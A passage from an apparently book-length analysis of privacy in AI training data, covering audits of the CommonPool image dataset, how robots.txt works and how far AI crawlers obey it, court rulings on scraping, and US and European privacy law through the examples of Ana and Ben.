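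Most of the missed faces were tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels (a square of 20 by 20), and many would be hard to recognise. The estimate also covers all 12.8 billion links, many of which were dead by April 2025. If the auditors drew their 100,000 from images that had downloaded, as they presumably did, a user who fetched the whole pool that month would have received nearer 86 million missed faces. But the auditors did not count images in which the program blurred one face and overlooked another, or faces that Rekognition missed as well. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 48 showed a child under 13. At the same rates, all 12.8 billion links would include over six million images of each kind.

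Rekognition found a face in about 19,000 of the 100,000 images, so the 854 the program missed are under 5 per cent of those. That error rate might be tolerable in a small collection, but in a pool of this size it leaves 100 million faces visible.

Users can also turn blurring off with a setting, and because the table records where the faces are, anyone who wants a collection of faces can use it to cut them out. The builders found that models trained on blurred images did about as well on their tests, which suggests that most users would see little drop in performance if they left blurring on. But users fetch the images themselves, so the builders cannot make them blur the faces. Blurring also does not remove names from captions, and the builders did not try to strip names, email addresses or identity numbers from the text. No law required even the filters they used. King and Saade (2026),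 in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, observe that without clear rules the public largely depends on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily.

### Why these people could not have known

Like Ben, some people in the dataset never posted anything themselves. The CVs contained referees' telephone numbers, the name of an applicant's father and the birth dates of applicants' children. The child in the hospital bed is in the same position, although a parent may well have agreed to the picture appearing in a news story or on a blog. Others supplied their own data, but for a purpose they understood. One high-school student gave an interview and a photograph for an article about a queer event, and the image and caption went into the dataset with the student's name.

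Most people who posted their own data did so too early to have had AI training in mind. The auditors looked for the 168 CVs in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found records for only 70, most of them from before 2022. That is thin evidence on its own, but the web snapshots used to build CommonPool also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so hardly anyone whose picture is in the dataset can have posted it after generative AI became widely known.

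People who know exactly what they posted can still lose track of it when it is copied to other sites. The auditors traced one social security number, in a military document, to a social media account under the holder's own name, but the link in CommonPool led to a copy on a different image-hosting site. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy. The CVs had also been copied to other sites, and 107 of the 168 came from image servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest.

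Publishing links instead of images gives people some protection. If someone takes a picture down everywhere, later users of the dataset can't fetch it. But they still get the caption, and users who already downloaded the picture still have it.

### Passing the data on

By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including the smaller versions, 2.2 million times. Nobody knows how many people or companies were behind those downloads, since one person can account for many. The builders intended the pool for academic research and said they did not condone its use in deployed products, but DataComp's download page offers the table under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. Under the page's terms, users bear all the risks of downloading and storing the images. Some people who asked for technical help with the download said they were doing it for a company.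 Companies seldom disclose their training data, so it is not known whether any commercial model has trained on CommonPool.

The use of LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that overlaps substantially with CommonPool, suggests that companies may use CommonPool in products. LAION-5B was also meant for research, and its creators advised against using it in products without careful investigation, but Stability AI, Midjourney and Google trained image generators on parts of it.

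Other datasets have also been made from CommonPool. The DataComp team selected 1.4 billion of the best entries and released them as DataComp-1B. *DataComp-12M*, which Apple released under its own licence, is a list of about 12 million entry numbers. The instructions for *datafilteringnetworks 2b* are to download CommonPool and then pick out the listed entries. A woman who discovered her CV in one of these datasets would have to work out which others contained it and who had downloaded each one.

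Corrections to a dataset spread less easily than the dataset itself. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, took it down that December and reissued it in August 2024 without the links to the detected material, but could not change the copies people already had.

There is still a good argument for openness. Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because its builders had published both the dataset and their own test of the face detector. The auditors worry that work like theirs will make developers more secretive. A secret dataset would spread less widely, but it could contain just as many passports, and outsiders could not find them.

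### Opting out of a dataset you have never heard of

People can ask to have their data removed in two ways. Hugging Face, which distributes the table, works with a company called Spawning AI, whose tool lets people search for their data and remove it. The builders also accept requests through a LAION web page, where the person identifies the entry by its sample number. To use either, a person must first suspect that she is in CommonPool and then find her row among 12.8 billion. Searching for her name won't help if the caption doesn't include it and reads, for example, "woman at desk".

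Better search tools would also make it easier to gather information about other people. LAION once ran a website where anyone could search LAION-5B by typing a description, and the dataset's creators recommended it as a way for people to find their own pictures. Hong and colleagues point out that it worked equally well for looking up someone else.

Even people who find their data in a dataset may not be able to get it removed. When one person discovered their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed, a LAION author replied that the website was responsible, since the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". He was partly right, because future crawlers can find an image that stays on its website. But asking the website to remove it does nothing about copies that users of the dataset have already made, so the patient needed both the website and LAION to act.

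A person could instead ask the AI developers directly. Knowing Machines' *Can I remove my personal data from GenAI training datasets?* describes a request under California's privacy law as the most promising way to find out, but only Californians can make one. Researchers at two Californian universities sent requests to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others. According to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the replies addressed the question about training data. A job-seeker whose CV was copied from Pinterest is unlikely to do better than these specialists in technology law.

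### Accessible and "publicly available"

All this data was publicly accessible, meaning that a server sent it to a crawler without requiring a password. Hong and colleagues argue that this does not make it "publicly available" in law. American state privacy laws exempt publicly available data, but in California and Oregon, for example, the exemption depends on whether a company could reasonably believe that the person had lawfully made the data public, or whether it came from a source such as government records or the mass media. A crawler collects a leaked passport and a press release in the same way and records nothing about who uploaded them or why. Hong and colleagues therefore argue that a company that scrapes indiscriminately has no reasonable basis for believing that its data meets either condition.

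One website in the sample, which accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the entries, or some 50 million in the full pool, was showing visitors a login screen by 2025. The dataset does not show whether the owner added the screen after the builders had collected the images, or whether it was already there and the image links worked without it. In the second case, the pictures may never have been public in the legal sense.

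The argument is persuasive against anyone who claims the exemption for the whole pool, but weaker against claims about particular entries. Around 113,000 items in the sample mention celebrities, and accounts in the applicants' own names had uploaded some of the CVs. Hong and colleagues accept that part of the pool probably qualifies, which is hard to reconcile with their flat statement elsewhere that CommonPool is not publicly available data. It is more defensible to say that some entries are exempt and others are not, and that a company can't tell which without examining each one, which scraping on this scale rules out.

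## What robots.txt can and cannot say

A company that scrapes without examining each entry can still find out whether a website's operator objects. Most well-known crawlers begin a visit by downloading robots.txt, a short file in which the operator lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. This is the most common way to refuse on the web. But the file can't show whether Ana consents, either by listing a page or by leaving it out, because she doesn't write it and its rules cover pages and programs rather than people.

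### From a complaint about traffic to a standard

Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 because crawlers were overwhelming his website. *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) workshop, recounts how other webmasters improved the idea and search engines adopted it. Robots.txt served as an informal standard for more than twenty years. In 2022 the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued a formal version, *RFC 9309*, which is about a dozen pages long. Koster wrote it with Illyes and two others, and all three co-authors work for Google.

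Koster designed robots.txt to stop programs from requesting too many pages, or the wrong ones, and naming the programs and the pages was enough for that. The file gives sites no way to specify what a crawler's owner may do with the text afterwards, because nobody needed one in 1994.

### A sample file, line by line

Suppose that the operator of Ana's forum publishes this file.

```
# Rules for crawlers
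User-agent: *
Disallow: /admin/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /about

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /admin/
Disallow: /members/
```

The line beginning with "#" is a comment, which crawlers skip. The other lines form three groups, each with one or more crawler names followed by rules.

The asterisk in the first group stands for any crawler that the file doesn't name elsewhere. These crawlers should not fetch pages whose path begins with "/admin/". They may fetch everything else, because the standard allows access to any page that no rule disallows.

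GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot gathers pages for Common Crawl. A site owner can use robots.txt to ask both crawlers to stay off the whole site with the rule "Disallow: /", because every address on the site begins with "/". Adding "Allow: /about" reopens one page, because the longer rule wins when two rules match the same address.

OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. The operator lets it read the forum but not the administrators' or members' pages. The operator has to repeat the "/admin/" line here because a crawler with its own group ignores the group with the asterisk.

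If Ana's post is at "/health/thread-4071", GPTBot and CCBot should not fetch it, but OAI-SearchBot may. A crawler that a new company launches tomorrow may also fetch it, because crawlers' owners choose the names and the site's operator could not have listed this one in advance.

### Why following it is voluntary

Koster and colleagues say that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules in robots.txt, and that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." They often use the word "MUST", for instance when they require a crawler that has downloaded the file to follow it, but this only defines what counts as conforming to the standard, and conforming is voluntary. The forum's server sends robots.txt and Ana's post as separate files, and it doesn't check whether a program that requests the post has read the rules.

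Robots.txt does not block crawlers, so Koster and colleagues suggest that operators who want a barrier require visitors to log in. A login would protect Ana's post from most crawlers, but it would turn away the other families she hoped to reach.

They also warn that listing an address in robots.txt makes it public. If Ana asked the operator to keep crawlers away from her thread alone, the operator would have to list the thread's address in a file anyone can open, which would point curious people to the page she was worried about.

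### The operator's choice is not Ana's

Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, a developer would learn very little from it about what Ana permits. She can't edit the file and may never have heard of it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that a lack of technical awareness and of control over the file seriously limits its use even by artists and other creators, who have a professional reason to care.

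The operator has its own reasons for allowing or blocking AI crawlers. A site that blocks them may lose visitors. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A forum that depends on advertising might therefore allow crawlers even if most of its members would rather block them. Or it might block them so that it can sell the same posts to an AI company. Nobody could tell from either decision what Ana thinks.

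Robots.txt rules apply to web addresses, so they cannot single out a person. An operator can disallow crawling of a site's health section, but not of everything about Ben, who may also appear in a thread about holidays or on a local newspaper's site, which has its own operator and robots.txt file.

The file also has no field for purpose. AI companies have partly made up for this by giving their crawlers different names for different jobs. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks to see, along with a similar set of three from Anthropic. Google went further with Google-Extended, a name that site operators can put in the file even though no separate crawler uses it. A rule for Google-Extended limits some of the ways Google's generative models use the content,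 while Google's ordinary crawler continues to collect it.

These names let an operator refuse training and accept search, but only as far as each company separates the two. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one visit for both purposes. Operators can't use CCBot's name to distinguish between purposes, because Common Crawl publishes its archive for anyone to use. Many operators don't distinguish between crawlers anyway. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1 per cent of the files in its sample contained only rules that applied to all crawlers.

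### Silence and delay

Under the standard, a crawler may fetch anything on a site that has no robots.txt, and anything that the file's rules don't cover. But if the request for robots.txt returns a server error, for example because the server is overloaded, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed. Ana therefore has more protection while a server is failing than she has on a working site with no robots.txt.

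Mehri and colleagues measured how often young companies' sites have no rules naming AI crawlers. On 7 October 2026, they requested robots.txt from the sites of 600 randomly sampled business-software and financial-technology firms backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor. They could determine the rules for 569 sites, including 73 that had no file. Of those 569 sites, 467 named no AI crawler, and only 18 (3.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.0 to 4.9) blocked at least one crawler that collects training data.

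The people who ran this study also run a company that sells measurements of how visible websites are in AI answers, and that business benefits from a finding that few start-ups block AI search. Still, they fixed their rules for classifying the files in advance and released the data without the sites' names. They also warn against reading intentions into the files, because a rule may come from a template that nobody at the start-up looked at. The same caution applies to the 467 firms. Some surely welcome AI crawlers, since they use their websites to advertise, but others may never have considered the question, and the files of both groups look the same.

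A new rule in robots.txt affects only future visits. Crawlers should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so one that follows the standard will normally pick up the rule by the next day. The standard does not require it to delete pages it has already fetched. If Ana wrote her post in 2012 and the operator blocked CCBot in 2024, Common Crawl could have twelve years of snapshots containing the post, and developers could have trained on any of them.

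### Refusals in CommonPool

Anyone who downloads CommonPool's pictures has to fetch them from the original servers. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* to find out how many of those servers now refuse AI crawlers.

The researchers took the English-language part of the smallest version of CommonPool, which had 4.8 million images still available, and ranked the websites hosting them. The top 50 sites accounted for about 2.1 million images. Large sites spread their images over many servers, so the researchers requested robots.txt from 96,436 addresses and received a usable file from 81,273. They then counted how many images came from servers whose robots.txt named a given crawler, and how many of those servers disallowed it entirely.

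| Name in the file | What the crawler does | Images on servers whose file has the name | Share with everything closed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects training data for OpenAI | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| CCBot | Collects pages for Common Crawl | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| Bytespider | Collects training data for ByteDance | 301,344 | 87.0% |
| ClaudeBot | Collects training data for Anthropic | 224,200 | All but one image |
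| Googlebot-Image | Finds pictures for Google's search engine | 224,268 | 0% |
| * (all others) | Anything | 475,139 | 3.9% |

Operators who mention an AI crawler nearly always do so to block it, but none of these servers completely blocked Google's image search. The robots.txt files covered about 1.13 million images, and nearly half of them are on servers that block GPTBot entirely.

A robots.txt rule that names GPTBot or ClaudeBot doesn't apply to a graduate student who downloads CommonPool's list of links and fetches the pictures to train a model. Only the rule for all other crawlers could apply, and it rarely blocks access to the whole server. An operator who blocked every AI company by name may well think the pictures are protected while people with the dataset continue to download them.

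Lee and colleagues were puzzled to find so many refusals of CCBot, because CommonPool's links come from Common Crawl, which respects robots.txt. They suggest that the operators added the rule after Common Crawl had saved their pages. The dates fit, since CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022 and the surge in refusals came later. Another possible explanation is that Common Crawl saved web pages, and the pictures on a page often sit on another company's server. The crawler would have checked the robots.txt file of the site with the page, while Lee and colleagues read the file of the server with the picture, so some of these refusals may never have applied to the original crawl.

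This separation is also a problem for consent. At least 45 per cent of the images from the top 50 sites came from companies that deliver or host content for other websites, so a photographer with a small website may depend on a file that neither she nor her web designer can change. The numbers for ClaudeBot and Googlebot-Image are so close that one very large host seems to account for most of both. If so, a single company sets the policy for about a fifth of the images whose robots.txt files the researchers could read.

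The study covers only the largest hosts, whose files may be quite unlike those of small sites. It also measures only what operators request, and the researchers point out that an operator often does not own the pictures.

### The growth of refusals

Before 2023, operators had little reason to write rules about AI. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, tracked the sources of several widely used text collections from April 2023 to April 2024. *terms.txt* (2026) reports the group's finding that almost no restrictions on AI crawlers existed at the start. A year later, they covered more than 5 per cent of all the text in these collections and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

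By 2026, it was common for popular sites to refuse AI crawlers. Andrews reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that the scraping company Zyte checked 11,100 of the world's most popular landing pages and found that about 40 per cent blocked AI crawlers. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3 per cent of the sites it checked block CCBot. Only 13 of the 569 start-ups in Mehri and colleagues' sample did so.

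The difference is not surprising, because a newspaper's articles are worth money as training data and a start-up's website is mostly advertising. But it shows that a rule in robots.txt depends little on the people a page describes. A news report about an accident victim is much more likely to be off limits to GPTBot than a company's page about its staff, for commercial reasons unrelated to anyone's privacy.

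### How far AI crawlers comply

The evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed, partly because different studies count different programs. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* cites an earlier test in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules they encountered. Mehri and colleagues describe a study in which Kim and colleagues placed controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded what visiting bots did. Compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter, which is unfortunate for a forum like Ana's, where a useful rule would be strict.

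TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to websites, reports higher rates of robots.txt violations. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.3 per cent of AI bの visits in the second quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt. Digiday cites a TollBit figure of 30 per cent of scrapes for the last quarter of that year. PPC Land reports that, in the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15 per cent of the page-fetching agents it identified on European sites had reached pages those sites had closed to them.

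These three numbers do not show a rise followed by a fall, because the last covers only Europe and only "page fetchers", which load a page when a chatbot user asks about it. TollBit also counts every request for a closed page as a violation, even if the bot's owner never promised to obey robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation states that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, since a person started the request, and Perplexity says the same of its own fetcher. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. TollBit also has a financial interest in the findings, because it earns its money from websites that find robots.txt insufficient.

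For Ana, the distinction between fetchers and training crawlers matters. When a chatbot opens her thread because a worried parent asked about the illness, it does something fairly close to what the retired plumber did on the train. A training crawler makes a lasting copy for purposes that no reader has in mind. The most encouraging evidence about training crawlers comes from tests of a few well-known companies, and it can't be extended to crawlers whose owners are unknown. Even for the well-known companies it is disputed, including in court in OpenAI's case.

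### Does the file bind anyone in the United States?

Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPTBot had scraped its websites although their robots.txt files disallowed it. Ziff Davis relied on a section of American copyright law that forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a protected work. Congress wrote that section with encryption and similar locks in mind.

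On 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim. In the ruling, quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, he compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Ziff Davis tried again, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt and later reconfigured GPTBot to disregard it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused to allow the new version (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). He reasoned that even if the allegations were true, the file has an effect only when a crawler's maker decides to heed it, so its requests are "precatory", meaning that they express a wish but aren't binding.

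Stein interpreted only one section of one statute. Eric Goldman's blog notes that American law still has no answer to the broader question, because a website might instead sue for trespass or under the federal law against computer hacking. The Supreme Court has suggested that the hacking law depends on whether a site's technological "gates" are up or down, and a scraper could cite Stein's comparison to argue that robots.txt isn't a gate. Reddit's case against the scraping company SerpApi relies on other technical barriers as well as robots.txt. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, this may avoid the weakness in Ziff Davis's claim.

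All these plaintiffs are companies defending their content. If a court eventually holds that robots.txt binds crawlers, forum operators will gain a right they can enforce, waive or sell. Ana would benefit only if her forum's operator wanted the same thing she does.

### An opt-out for authors in Europe

European copyright law gives the file a firmer role. A 2019 directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has opted out. For works on the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

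The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested this rule after LAION, the publisher of the LAION-5B dataset, downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency. The agency's website prohibited automated downloading, but on 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg decided that this was not enough. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the agency had written its reservation in natural language, without using a protocol such as robots.txt. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls the decision the first in which a European court seriously examined what "machine-readable" means for AI.

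The court did not make robots.txt compulsory. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, Kneschke's opt-out failed because he had not proved that software that could reliably understand an opt-out written as an ordinary sentence was widely available in late 2021, when LAION made the copy. Language models now read such sentences easily, so the same words might count as an opt-out today. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

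The result is odd if treated as a test of what someone wanted. Anyone who read the agency's terms would have known that it refused, but the refusal failed because a program could not have interpreted it. The copyright rule is meant to let machines sort millions of pages without human help, so it may reasonably require a machine-readable signal. That makes it very different from a rule about what a person has agreed to.

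It also protects only people who hold rights in the work. Ana probably owns the copyright in her post, but the operator controls the robots.txt file that would reserve it. Ben has no copyright to reserve, because he wrote nothing and the facts of his illness are not a work.

European law is unsettled even for authors. In *Like Company v Google*, the EU's Court of Justice is considering whether the exception covers the training of language models at all (IP Helpdesk, 2026). The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, concluded on 3 November 2026 that chatbots which reuse press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert.

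### What the European privacy regulators propose

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 discuss robots.txt in relation to personal data, with almost no mention of copyright. In paragraph 45, the board says that neither the "absence or non-applicability" of a robots.txt file nor putting one's own data on a public page is consent under the GDPR.

"Non-applicability" covers the case where a robots.txt file exists but has no rule for the crawler. Under the technical standard, the crawler may proceed in that case, just as it may when there is no file. The board accepts neither case as permission from the people on the page. An engineer can therefore be right that robots.txt allows a crawler to fetch Ana's post and still not have her consent. The board's paragraph will stop few developers, because few rely on consent.

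Paragraph 37 may affect them more. There the board lists measures for collecting no more personal data than necessary, including leaving out websites that "clearly oppose" scraping through technical means such as robots.txt. The board also treats such restrictions as relevant to what a site's users can reasonably expect. Guidelines don't have the force of law, but national regulators generally follow them, so a European developer that ignored robots.txt could find it harder to defend its scraping.

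A robots.txt file does not always make clear whether a site's operator opposes AI training. The sample file above blocks GPTBot and CCBot from the forum but allows crawlers it doesn't name. A new developer could argue that the operator objects only to the two organisations that run those crawlers. A regulator could reply that anyone who blocks the main collectors of training data clearly objects to training. The draft does not specify which reading applies, although many real files resemble the sample.

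### The objection that the file is a poor proxy

Hinfey (2026), chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, objects to paragraph 37 in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*. Hinfey argues that robots.txt was designed to manage automated traffic and can't identify which parts of a page are personal data. Platforms write the file, and their users have no say in it. Someone may want everyone to see what she posts on a social network, and the platform may then adopt a policy against AI that she never asked for. Hinfey agrees with the board that a missing file is not consent, but argues that, by the same logic, the presence of a file cannot be a prohibition.

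Zyte would benefit directly from a weaker paragraph 37. Most of Zyte's factual points are still correct, and they are why robots.txt is useless as evidence of Ana's consent.

However, the slogan doesn't follow from them. Only the person herself can give consent, so a file she didn't write can't supply it, but a reason to leave her data alone can come from someone else. A librarian who puts up a sign forbidding photographs in the reading room isn't speaking for any particular reader, but a visitor with a camera should still take the sign into account, especially because readers may have sat down there relying on it. Wrongly including data can also be harder to undo than wrongly excluding it. If the file keeps a willing person's post out of a dataset, she can publish it elsewhere, but someone whose diagnosis wrongly goes into one may never get it out.

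Hinfey's argument about competition is stronger. Under the draft, a dominant platform could edit a text file to make it harder for everyone else to scrape its users' data lawfully, while still training its own models on that data or licensing it to partners it selects. Small competitors and academic researchers would be shut out, and users would be no better informed. This worry is realistic because, in Lee and colleagues' figures, a few hosts decide for enormous numbers of pictures. It is a reason to hold platforms to the same standard when they use the data themselves, but it does little to justify ignoring their refusals.

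Hinfey would prefer regulators to look at how scrapers protect people, above all by anonymizing data. Anonymization could help Ben more than any rule in robots.txt, if it worked on a sentence containing his first name, town and diagnosis. But the developer would still have copied the sentence before anonymizing it, without asking either of them.

### Proposed replacements

Several groups want to replace robots.txt or add to it, and the field is scattered. IPTC, for example, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers who want to opt out of data mining. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* argues that for opt-outs to work across so many systems, they need a common vocabulary, so that "no training" means the same thing in all of them.

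In January 2025, the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to agree on terms for different uses of content, such as training, and on ways of attaching those terms to web pages, including a new line in robots.txt. By the end of 2025, the group had published drafts but no finished standard. Some crawlers have informally recognised instructions for single pages and files since 1996, and a separate draft submitted to the IETF in 2024 would standardise these instructions.

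The internet company Cloudflare has already introduced a line called Content-Signal, which lets an operator state separately whether it accepts search, use in AI answers and AI training. In principle, this fills the gap about purpose. Mehri and colleagues found the line on 26 of their 569 sites but did not test whether any AI company reads it. Cloudflare adds such lines automatically to the files it manages for customers, so the preference may come from Cloudflare, which is even further removed from Ana than the forum's operator.

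Cloudflare can also block crawlers on its own network, which enforces the operator's request. Since 15 September 2026 it has blocked training crawlers by default for new customers, but only on pages with advertisements, reasoning that an advertisement shows the owner wanted human visitors. A patient forum that joined in October and carried advertising would be protected automatically, but a volunteer-run forum without advertising would have to switch the blocking on, even though its members' stories are just as private.

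Other proposals introduce new files, such as ai.txt, which resembles robots.txt but is aimed at AI developers. The paper *terms.txt* dismisses ai.txt as another declaration that nothing enforces, and proposes a protocol through which AI agents would obtain a website's consent and pay for access. Payment would give companies a reason to take refusals seriously, but the money and the power to refuse would go to whoever runs the site.

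Lee and colleagues come closest to informed consent. They want one recognised channel where data owners can state their wishes, and they prefer asking permission in advance to letting people opt out. But because ownership is so hard to trace online, in their study they treat whoever put a picture on a web page as its owner. If Ana posts a photograph of Ben on her blog, Ana, not Ben, counts as the owner.

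## Public data in United States privacy law

In the United States, a developer's duties towards Ana and Ben depend mainly on whether the information in her post was already public. No general federal privacy statute covers businesses, but 21 states have broad ones. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026), a comparison by a technology-policy think tank, found that all 21 exclude "publicly available" data from the data they protect. If the exclusion covers Ana's post, she and Ben have no right under these laws to object to its use or to have it deleted, and the developer doesn't have to show that either consented.

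### California's definition

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 lets Californians find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and stop its sale. Personal information is anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or household, unless it is "publicly available". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), an attempt to change the definition of that term, includes the current version, which has three parts.

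- *Government records:* information "lawfully made available from federal, state, or local government records", such as property registers.
- *Public release:* information, if the business has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the person it describes, or "widely distributed media", lawfully made it public.
- *Passing on:* information made available by someone the person told, as long as the person did not restrict it "to a specific audience".

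Biometric information, such as a faceprint, does not count as publicly available if a business collected it without the person's knowledge. A separate exemption covers truthful, lawfully obtained information about "a matter of public concern".

The exemption used to be much narrower. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026), the original Act exempted only government records, and only if the business used them for a purpose compatible with the government's purpose in keeping or publishing them. That condition resembled contextual integrity because it depended on where information was going as well as where it came from. The legislature removed the condition in 2019. In 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the Act in other ways but added the clauses on releasing information publicly and passing it on.

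The Act defines consent strictly, as a "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous indication of the consumer's wishes" about a narrowly defined purpose. Accepting general terms of use is not enough. By that standard, posting on an open forum is not consent to AI training, but a developer covered by the exemption never has to meet the standard. Even without the exemption, California would seldom require consent, because it mostly gives people a right to opt out. ITIF lists it as one of only three states that don't require an opt-in for sensitive data.

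The Act applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, for example those that buy, sell or share the information of at least 100,000 people or households a year. It usually does not cover a non-profit organisation that publishes a dataset.

### Ana and Ben in California and Colorado

If Ana lives in California, what she wrote about herself very probably falls under public release, because she posted it on a page anyone could read. But if Hong and colleagues' argument about CommonPool is right, a company that scraped the forum without looking at it may have no reasonable basis for believing that she made it public.

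It is less clear whether Ben's diagnosis is exempt. He did not release it to the public, and whether a patient forum counts as "widely distributed media" is debatable. The developer's best chance is the clause on information passed on by someone the person told. Ben told his sister Ana, who told the forum, so the diagnosis is exempt unless he asked her to keep it within the family. As worded, the clause does not protect a business that merely has good reason to believe Ben set no limit, so the exemption depends on what he said to Ana, which the developer does not know.

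The advocacy group Consumer Reports warns that this clause could "swallow the whole of CCPA", in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. People give information to dozens of companies and rarely have a way to tell each one not to share it, so a literal reading of the clause would exempt most of what those companies pass on.

Colorado has no such clause. Its definition, according to Byte Back (2022), covers government records and information that a company has reason to believe "the consumer has lawfully made available to the general public". Ben is the consumer when the information is about him. He obviously didn't write a post about "my brother", so his diagnosis probably remains protected if his first name and town are enough to identify him. Colorado also requires opt-in consent for sensitive data, which includes diagnoses, so a developer covered by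 the law would seem to need Ben's permission, even though it could use what Ana wrote about herself without asking her.

This protection may help Ben little in practice, because he doesn't know that a developer has the post, and few state privacy laws let individuals sue.

### Attempts to narrow the exemption

In 2024 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, proposed that information gathered by "automated mass data extraction techniques" should not count as publicly available. This would have removed the exemption from most training data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008* (2024) quotes a coalition of business associations, which responded that public information "does not suddenly become nonpublic" because of how someone accesses it. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the proposal.

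Another part of the bill, which survived, clarifies that personal information can exist inside AI systems that can output it. The coalition had objected to an earlier wording, arguing that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, contain no personal data. *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024), a memo to the board of California's privacy agency, cites evidence that models can reveal such data. Researchers at Indiana University gave ChatGPT the names and email addresses of some *New York Times* reporters, and later queries produced names and addresses of that kind. So if Ben's diagnosis is not exempt, his rights may extend to a model that can repeat it.

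Senate Bill 435, in its 2026 form, would instead have deleted the clause on information passed on by others and removed the words "reasonable basis to believe" from the clause on public release. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, recommended that the agency support the bill, on the grounds that whether someone has made information public depends on the facts, not on what a company believes. The business coalition replied that companies would become liable for things they could not know, such as a government office's failure to black out part of a record. It added that a conference speaker whose name the organisers had published could later claim that the list was private. An Assembly committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, so the definition has not changed. The bill would have helped Ben but not Ana, because she made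 her post public.

California has made deletion easier in other ways. A state website lets people send one request to every registered data broker, without guessing which ones have their information. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that the governor has signed a bill extending the right to deletion, which previously covered only information a business collected *from* a person, to information it collected *about* them. The bill could matter a great deal to Ben because scraped data isn't collected from the person it describes, but neither measure applies to publicly available information.

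A new rule in Connecticut has the same gap. It requires privacy notices to state whether a company uses personal data to train large language models, according to the National Law Review. The state's law does not count publicly available data as personal data, so a developer that trained only on such data could presumably state that it does not use personal data for training.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn

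The best-known American case on scraping public pages was about access to a company's computers. hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles for Keeper, a product that told employers which of their staff other companies were most likely to recruit. In 2017, LinkedIn demanded that hiQ stop. hiQ sued and asked for an order preserving its access during the case. LinkedIn argued that further scraping would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization".

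The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for hiQ in 2019 and, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, again in 2022. The judges thought that fetching pages LinkedIn shows to everyone was probably not unauthorised access, because hiQ did not have to get past a password or similar barrier. They did not decide that hiQ was entitled to the data, and in November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The next month hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 against it.

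LinkedIn did cite its members' privacy, arguing that many people with public profiles would not want their employers to know they might be looking for another job. More than 50 million members had used a setting that stops LinkedIn from announcing changes to their profiles. The judges replied that these members may just have wanted to spare their contacts the notifications. The court saw little evidence that people with public profiles expect privacy in what they post, and added that "it is doubtful that they do" (quoted in Xiao, 2021, *Bad Bots*).

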